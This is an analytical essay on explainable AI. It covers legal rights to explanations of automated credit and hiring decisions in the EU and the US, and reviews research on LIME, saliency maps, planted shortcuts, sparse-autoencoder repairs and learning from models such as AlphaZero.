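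The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). According to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. Dun & Bradstreet had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used, and how. Giving her the algorithm or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be intelligible to her.

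The Court also suggested telling people how much the result would have changed with different data. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the judgment supports Wachter and colleagues' method, although it rejects their reading of the law.

The Court ruled that a company which considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. A credit agency in the EU therefore can't refuse access just by calling its formula proprietary, as the company behind COMPAS did, though the person may still see less than they asked for.

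Agencies cannot avoid the duty by leaving the final decision to the lender. Under the earlier SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can also request a clear explanation, human intervention and a review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person made the final decision.

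Article 86 of the AI Act covers other important decisions, including many in hiring. People may ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and Górski concludes that credit scoring therefore falls under the Consumer Credit Directive.

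It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so an employer could argue that no hiring tool legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The regulation also exempts many systems that were on the market before 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly. An employer that keeps using an old tool might avoid the duty well after 2027.

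Górski's more basic objection is that technical explanations can be a "regulatory fiction" that formally satisfies the rules without helping anyone. In the invented example, the lender can truthfully report that the applicant scored 25 and needed 40. This does not explain why a pound of card debt should lower the score three times as much as a pound of income raises it. Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions by legal and social standards as well as explain the calculation. Applicants could contest this justification, but a lender's lawyers could write a good one without looking at the model. Applicants need both the justification and the explanation, because a justification is useless to them if the lender actually refused them for some other reason.

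### American notices of refusal

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but for decades lenders have had to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this to mean that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the Bureau withdrew those circulars on 12 May 2025, while the duty in the statute remained. A Colorado statute requires explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

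The notices give specific reasons but are of limited use to applicants. The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a denial, even when an applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

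The commentary also accepts more than one way to pick the reasons from a credit score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant is 25 points below the first average for credit history and 15 points below it for debt. Against the second average, the gaps are 10 points for credit history and 17 for debt. The main reason is then credit history under the first method and debt under the second.

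### When methods give different reasons

With modern attribution methods the choice is wider still. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into methods that disagreed about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six popular methods, including SHAP, the method that uses Shapley values, on four datasets. One of their measures takes the $k$ inputs that each method ranks highest and counts how many the two lists have in common:

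$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{number of inputs on both lists}}{k}$$

If two methods each produce five main reasons for a refusal and three of them are the same, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared reasons to have the same rank, or to push the score in the same direction. The methods often disagreed by these measures.

Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. The data scientists mostly relied on rules of thumb, such as choosing the method they knew best, the one with the more appealing theory, or the explanation that matched their expectations. Choosing by expectation is especially bad when people are meant to contest the reasons they are given, because it filters out the surprising reasons that might reveal a fault.

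Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they may measure different things, as the two ways of calculating SHAP do. But a refused applicant can't tell what the lender's method measured, and a lender with several defensible lists of reasons can send the least embarrassing one. A provider can also produce explanations that hide what a model relies on.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, 2022) accept that explanation methods can be unreliable and that people favour explanations that confirm their beliefs. They reply that every technology can fail, and that training and awareness of the methods' weaknesses can keep them useful. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital, where both the doctor reading the explanation and the people who chose the method want the right diagnosis. But a lender and a refused applicant have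 opposing interests, so the applicant needs either a rule that sets the explanation method in advance or an outsider who can run the model.

### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

A person can contest a decision only if they notice that something is wrong with it. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments with 3,800 participants that tested whether readable models help people notice such problems. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only the inputs and the estimate. The models' predictions were essentially identical, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

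People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, as one would hope, but they were no more inclined to follow its advice when it was good. When the model badly misjudged an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting it than people who could not. The researchers attributed this to information overload, since the extra numbers seemed to distract people from the odd apartment. Rudin's case for readable models does not depend on casual users catching mistakes, but the result is a reason not to assume that an applicant or a busy loan officer will spot an error just because they can see the formula.

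In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Written explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Answering factual questions is very different from treating patients, but the result casts doubt on Hatherley and colleagues' hope that seeing the reasons for advice will lead doctors to accept mainly good advice.

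None of these participants was trying to overturn a decision about themselves. Someone reading their own refusal letter knows their income and has a strong motive to look for errors, so they may do better than the experiments suggest. But they may do worse if a fluent letter convinces them that there is nothing to dispute. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. For refused applicants, that would mean counting how many errors they find and how many refusals they get reversed with each kind of explanation. European borrowers are now entitled to request a review, so lenders and regulators could collect those figures from ordinary cases.

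## The aim of finding and removing wrong correlations

A developer who distrusts a model can run it on any input, change the data and train it again, which a refused applicant usually can't do. Developers also have a clearer measure of success. An explanation has helped them if it reveals a fault that the usual tests missed, or if it leads to a repair that holds on new data. The explanations that revealed the asthma rule and the copyright tag on the horse photographs meet the first standard. But people retell those cases because the explanations worked, so the cases are a poor guide to how often explanations miss faults or raise false alarms.

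### A simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a post hoc method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It treats the model as a black box and fits a simple model that imitates it near a single input. For a photograph, it takes four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
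3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the patches to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

Let $f$ be the black box, $g$ the weighted sum, and $z'$ a list of ones and zeros for the visible and grey patches in the copy $z$. LIME chooses $g$ to minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

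Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy $z$ and the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. A limit on the number of patches in $g$ keeps the explanation short.

In an invented example, a black box classifies a photograph with two patches, an animal and some snow. It gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 when both are visible, 0.85 for the snow alone, 0.15 for the animal alone and 0.10 for neither. The sum $g=0.10+0.75\,(\text{snow})+0.05\,(\text{animal})$ fits all four outputs exactly, so the snow raised the probability fifteen times as much as the animal did.

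When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten words from each review, it recovered over 90% of the words that mattered to the models. But LIME explains how a model labels an image only in terms of patches of that image. It couldn't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", however the patches were chosen, because the sepia covers the whole photograph.

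To test whether people could use the explanations, the researchers trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

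| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped the students recognise the role of the snow, although almost half had already thought of it unaided. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because nobody saw explanations of a reliable classifier, and being asked twice may make anyone suspicious.

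The same paper has a better example, because nobody planted the fault. Researchers often used a collection of online newsgroup posts to train classifiers to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. One such classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this fault.

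They then collected 819 web pages on each subject as a new test. The original classifier labeled 57.3% of the pages correctly, and a version trained without many of the misleading words labeled 69.0% correctly. On the held-out newsgroup posts, the original had scored 94.0% and the new version 88.6%, so a developer who relied on those posts would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

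People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, could make the repair. They read explanations of ten posts and marked words that seemed irrelevant. The classifier was then retrained, and others repeated the process for two more rounds. Each round took under four minutes on average, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. These results meet both standards of success, but the case was favourable because anyone can see that "Host" has nothing to do with religion.

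### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

For images, developers more often use saliency maps, the simplest of which mark each pixel by how fast the score $S$ for a class changes as that pixel changes:

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

These maps can be noisy, so researchers devised variants that look cleaner. Guided BackProp discards negative values as the calculation passes back through the network. Other methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

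In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back, and redrew the maps after each layer. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

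Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided BackProp failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without having learned anything. A developer could therefore see a clear bird in such a map even if the network could not recognise birds.

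For methods that multiply by the pixel's value, randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the class, but the maps still looked much the same to the eye. This is partly because multiplying by a pixel value of 0 always gives 0. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so the map shows the shape of the digit whatever the network does.

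The tests in *Sanity Checks* can show that a method is unsuitable but not that it is reliable, since a map can change with the weights and still miss a shortcut. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the same method's maps changed by different amounts in different models, and concluded that developers should test each pairing of method and model.

### Planting a shortcut and hiding it from the user

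In a more demanding experiment, researchers train a model on a known shortcut and give its explanations to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For the hand X-rays, from which the model estimates bone maturity, they put the tag on the images of every child who had not reached puberty.

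They confirmed the fault without using any explanation. They took images the model had put in other classes, added the signal, and counted how many moved into the chosen class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved and sound if fewer than 10% did.

When an image contained the tag, the faulty models' saliency maps usually marked it, but the sound models' maps often did too. The researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the faulty model scored 0.71 and the sound model 0.76. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blurred background.

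A user who doesn't know about the tag may well be looking at images without one. The paper concludes that the maps then give no warning, but its own figures show that the maps did differ. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps for the faulty and sound models with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper's rule of thumb counts as weak. However, a developer with only one model has no sound model to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of every type. But a difference that a score can detect is of little use until a person can recognise it as a fault.

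Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw saliency maps, some saw scores for how much the output depended on named concepts, and some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty model.

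| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

The median rating fell below the midpoint only among participants who had both a warning and the concept scores. All three kinds of explanation lowered unwarned participants' rating of the flawed model by a point, which was not enough for them to reject it. The maps and concept scores did this without lowering the rating of a sound model.

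This result seriously weakens the claim that explanations reveal faults nobody suspects. A saliency map isn't needed once someone suspects the tag, because they can paste it onto other images and watch the output, as the researchers did. LIME's success with the newsgroups shows that people can discover a cue through explanations when it is a readable word and they see many examples. The planted-shortcut results give reason to expect much less from maps of pixels.

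Searching the data can turn up suspicious correlations to test, but a model may not use all of them. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looks for features of the text that predict a label too well, then removes each one and measures how much a text classifier's output changes. One of its tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The program found pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, a pattern that multiplied the odds of one label by ten. Neither of the two models tested relied on it.

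### Repair through named concepts

After finding a fault, developers have to remove it without ruining the rest of the model. One approach is to design the model so that people can correct it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, splits the prediction into two stages:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=h(\hat c)$$

The first stage predicts concepts that experts have named, and the second computes the final output from those concepts alone. For X-rays of arthritic knees, the concepts are findings that radiologists record, such as a narrowed joint space, and the final output is a grade of severity. If the model misses the narrowing, a radiologist can enter the right value, and the second stage then recalculates the grade. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) reports that such corrections significantly improved the predictions.

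The second stage cannot use a hospital tag directly, because "hospital tag" is not on the list of concepts. But the first stage is an ordinary network, so if narrowed joints are more common at one hospital, it can learn to predict narrowing from that hospital's tag. Readers will then be unable to see the shortcut from the concept's name.

Labeling the concepts also takes a lot of expert work. Radiologists had assessed most of them only in participants who had arthritis in at least one knee. Some findings were so rare that the model couldn't learn them, and including them made the grades less accurate, so the researchers left them out. A new task generally needs a new list of concepts. If an expert has to check the concepts on every X-ray, the model saves much less work.

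### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to repair a classifier using sparse autoencoders instead of labelled concepts. The classifier reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could make no mistakes on this data by using gender alone. Testing it on held-out biographies from the same source could not reveal whether it did so.

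The classifier was a linear model that read the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Marks and colleagues first estimated how much each dictionary item contributed to its decisions. Zeroing every item in turn would take too long, so they used the slope of the loss $m$ with respect to the item's activation $a$:

$$\text{effect of setting } a \text{ to } 0\;\approx\;-a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

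Removing an item with an activation of 3 and a slope of −0.2 would raise the loss by an estimated 0.6. In practice, the researchers averaged the slope over several points between the two activations, which is slower but more accurate.

This left 67 features. The researchers read the passages that activated each one and judged that 55 had nothing to do with the job, including one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero and, in a further step, retrained the linear classifier on the same one-sided biographies. Then they tested everything on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

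| Method | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

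If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about half the time. The repaired classifier's predictions nearly do, and it is as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data. Concept bottleneck probing, the main alternative, compares each biography with 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and classifies it by those similarities. The researchers also wanted to remove neurons by hand but could not interpret them. Even when they chose neurons using the balanced data, which the other repairs did not use, the result was much worse. The comparison predates the 2026 work on describing neurons, which might narrow the gap.

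This is good evidence that the method can repair a model so that it works where the shortcut fails, but weaker evidence that it can uncover an unknown shortcut. Marks and colleagues say the method works without knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but they had built the gender shortcut themselves and then judged the features. Nobody in the study had to look for a shortcut without knowing what it was, as Adebayo's uninformed participants did. Also, a developer who can find some biographies of female professors can train on those instead. The method is most useful when such examples don't exist, for instance when every positive case comes from one hospital and every negative case from another.

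### The same repair in larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. These are the shares of professions that each method got right:

| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 70.8% |
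| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Features removed | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 95.7% |

In the small model, removing the features produced most of the improvement. In the larger models, it helped little until the researchers retrained the classifier. Removal alone did lower the classifier's match with gender to about 52%, so the classifier had probably lost the gender cue without learning to read the profession well. With retraining, the repair still succeeded, but its lead over concept bottleneck probing shrank from ten percentage points in the small model to about four and then one in the larger models.

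Yin and colleagues also replaced the search for influential features with a lasso, a regression that keeps only a few inputs. The lasso uses only correlations between features and the outcome, with no interventions. It was about eight times as fast on both Gemma models, not counting the time people spent reading features, and the repaired classifiers were slightly more accurate. Intervening therefore added little to the choice of features here. The evidence that the repair worked came from removing the selected features and testing the classifiers on balanced data.

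Other researchers turned the repair into a test of the dictionaries themselves. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, has a program choose the features to remove, and scores the result as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{score}=\frac{A_{\text{after removal}}-A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced training}}-A_{\text{original}}}$$

By this formula, the hand-made repair of Pythia-70M would score $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)$, or 0.86, before retraining. The repairs of the two Gemma models would score 0.13 and 0.25.

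Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the automated score is a bad way to rank dictionaries. When the program removed 500 features, the score fell as a dictionary's training went on, though training should improve a dictionary. With only ten removed, it still fell for two of the four dictionaries in one comparison. On artificial data whose true features Chanin knew, removing many features gave worse dictionaries higher scores. The repair by Marks and colleagues is still valid, because its accuracy was measured directly on balanced biographies. But developers can't use the score to tell whether new dictionaries would make such repairs easier.

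Readable features alone also don't protect a classifier from shortcuts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained classifiers on ordinary text and tested them on altered text, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers that used one dictionary item often did worse than plain logistic regression on the raw activations. Orgad and colleagues describe targeted repairs as "not yet fully practical", and point to a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods.

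### A neuron for doctors or for men

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for explanations that developers mean to act on. A claim should be falsifiable, so that some experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, which for them includes holding on data unlike the data it came from. And it should be predictive, so that developers can tell which untried inputs will cause problems. They rate four families of methods, by judgment rather than measurement, and find that none meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models are falsifiable but not predictive, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because their features depend on the training data. The explanation "it looks for snow" would meet all three, since it predicts that the model will label a husky in snow as a wolf, which anyone can test with a photograph.

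Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The translation needs a masculine or feminine article for "doctor", and the model chooses the masculine "el". Suppose researchers find a neuron that controls this choice, and that in their data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model is assigning gender by profession. Or it might detect men, which would mean the model is only expressing the gender of the person described.

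| Person in the sentence | In the data? | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Yes | Active | Active |
| Female nurse | Yes | Inactive | Inactive |
| Female doctor | No | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | No | Inactive | Active |

Both readings fit every sentence the researchers have, so a probe for "doctor" and a probe for "man" would have identical accuracy. Switching the neuron off doesn't distinguish the readings either, because the "el" disappears under both. That experiment shows that the neuron controls the article, but it doesn't show what activates the neuron. An explanation drawn from confounded data is also confounded, however carefully researchers intervene inside the network. To tell the two readings apart, they need a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse.

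The biographies of male professors and female nurses had this flaw, but the repair still worked because Marks and colleagues had trained their dictionaries on a large general collection of text and interpreted each feature by the passages that activated it there. In those passages, unlike in the biographies, words about women and words about nursing often appear separately.

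## The aim of learning about the world from a model

Finding out whether a neuron detects doctors or men teaches developers something about their model, but scientists often train a model only to learn about something else, such as a disease, a molecule or a game. They follow Breiman's advice to predict accurately first and then try to understand why. They reason that a model that predicts well must have picked up some regularity, and they hope that explaining the model will reveal that regularity and teach them something new about the world.

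This argument can fail at each step. The regularity may come from how people collected the data. The X-ray networks could exploit a real difference in how often two hospitals recorded pneumonia, but finding that difference is not a discovery about lungs. An explanation may also misidentify what the model uses. Even a faithful explanation describes only one model, and others that predict equally well may rely on something else, as with Breiman's two interchangeable hepatitis variables. Finally, a correct explanation of a correlational model gives scientists a correlation, but they usually want to know about causes.

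That correlation is only a hypothesis until a separate experiment tests it, but it can still be valuable. In the leukaemia simulation by Chen and colleagues, 40 of 1,000 genes affected the response to a drug. A biologist who can test only 50 genes would find two of the 40, on average, by choosing at random. If an explanation ranked 20 of the 40 among its top 50, the biologist would find 20 by testing those 50 instead. The other 30 suggestions would waste only laboratory time, because the experiments would show that they were wrong. A refused loan applicant has no similar way to catch an explanation's errors, so a method that is too unreliable for a refusal letter may be good enough for choosing experiments.

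### Whether opacity is the obstacle

Philosophers disagree about how much scientists need to know about the model. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to learning from a neural network is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

Sullivan starts from a much simpler model. Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He put two types of coin on a checkerboard. Whenever more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other type, he moved it to the nearest free square. The coins ended up in separate clusters, although the rule allowed a good deal of mixing. The model was completely transparent, but it showed only how segregation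 could arise. Researchers tested it against real neighbourhoods many years later and found limited evidence that such preferences are an actual cause. Conversely, someone who runs Schelling's model on a computer without knowing how the program carries out each step can learn just as much about segregation.

Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients. It predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. Without looking inside it, researchers can conclude that past medical records contain enough information to help predict schizophrenia. They can't conclude why anyone develops it, which Sullivan attributes to a lack of evidence about how the information in those records relates to the development of the disorder. Sullivan's more favourable example is a network that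 detects melanoma in photographs of skin, because dermatologists already have plenty of evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer.

Sullivan is clearly right that transparency is not enough. Anyone could read the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, but it would have been wrong to take it as a discovery about the disease. Sullivan's claim that opacity matters so little is harder to accept. Schelling's rule provides a possible cause, so researchers knew what to look for in real neighbourhoods. Deep Patient gives them nothing comparable to test until somebody works out what it relies on. In the melanoma case, the evidence for the link existed before the network, so it isn't obvious what the network added to anyone's understanding of the disease.

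Sullivan accepts that scientists need a rough idea of how a model works, and holds that saliency maps can supply it, for example by revealing that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them. But in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, the maps often failed to reveal such shortcuts, so scientists may not know whether they have that rough idea.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, disputes the comparison to toy models like Schelling's and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern in observations without representing what produces it, as a tide table compiled from past tides does. If this is the better comparison, more evidence of the kind Sullivan asks for may not be enough. Good predictions on new patients would strengthen the connection between Deep Patient and the world, as another year of correct predictions would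 for the tide table, but neither would supply a mechanism.

Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022), gives transparency more weight. The more harm a wrong conclusion could do, the more outside evidence scientists need for a model, and the more they need to know about how it reaches its inferences.

### From a network to the laboratory

The argument can also be judged by its results. One of the best-tested cases is a search for antibiotics that Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2023. They measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection, and whether the compounds were toxic to human cells. They trained neural networks on these measurements, then used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

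The team then searched each of the most promising compounds for a rationale, a part of the molecule that accounted for the network's high score. Compounds with the same rationale formed a possible new class of antibiotic. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and the ones that worked were concentrated in the classes defined by the rationales. One class was active against MRSA, a strain that resists common antibiotics, and reduced infections in mice, but it had not been tested in people.

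In a case from January 2026, Goodfire examined how a network trained by the company Prima Mente distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. The network had been trained on fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood, and the analysis suggested that it used the length of the fragments. The companies built a simpler classifier based on fragment length and reported that it also worked on an independent group of patients.

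That is better evidence than a good score on the original patients, but it does not explain the disease. The length of the fragments in a sample can also depend on how long the blood stood before a laboratory processed it. If patients and healthy volunteers gave blood at different clinics, a network could learn to tell the clinics apart, as the X-ray networks could learn to identify the hospital. An independent group helps to rule this out only if its samples were handled differently. Researchers would still have to find out in the laboratory why Alzheimer's disease would change the fragments.

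Scientists can also test a model's prediction without knowing how the model reached it. In October 2025 Google and Yale described a language model trained on records of gene activity in cells. They used it to screen more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model picked out silmitasertib, a drug not known for this effect. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug did little alone, but when it was combined with a low dose of interferon, the cells displayed about 50% more of the molecules that make them visible to the immune system. The antibiotic rationales were more useful to chemists than a list of promising compounds, because they identified which part of the molecule to keep while varying the rest.

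### New chess ideas from AlphaZero

In chess there is almost no link uncertainty. The rules are known, and a program that plays chess is playing the real game, so researchers can concentrate on whether people can learn from it. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. In 2022 *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that probes could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people did not already have.

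AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in the space of the network's activations. They took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in some position, along with a worse one that the search had considered, and looked for a direction that satisfied

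$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\qquad\text{at every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the better and the worse continuation. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers added a penalty on large weights to favour one that used few activations. For plans meant to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, hoping to find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

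To find out which directions represented useful concepts, the researchers tried teaching the concepts to another network. For each concept, they collected more positions that satisfied the same conditions. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's top move in less than a fifth of these positions. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of the positions and tested it on the others. Students learned a concept faster from the positions collected for it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The researchers eliminated 97.6% of the concepts at this stage.

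The next filter was for novelty. The researchers extracted the main patterns in the network's activations on positions from grandmasters' games, and did the same for AlphaZero's own games. They then measured how well each set of patterns could reconstruct a concept:

$$\text{novelty}=\text{error using human games}-\text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

Suppose a concept is the direction $(3,4)$, and activations on human games vary only along the first axis while those on AlphaZero's games vary along both. The closest match from human games is $(3,0)$, with a squared error of 16. AlphaZero's games give an exact match, so the novelty is 16. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of concepts passed both filters. But the novelty score depends on the games people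 have played, and grandmasters may know ideas they rarely get to use.

Four top grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four. They solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

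| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and, with this mix of rises and falls, the usual calculation across the 13 concepts gives at least 0.3. The gain would still be larger than chance alone would usually produce, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

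The cause of the gain is also uncertain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They think this is less likely with top players, who already look for unobvious ideas. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play on unrelated puzzles could have identified the cause, but the study had none. The researchers did have a control for the student networks, some of which trained on random positions. They reasonably call the result a proof of concept.

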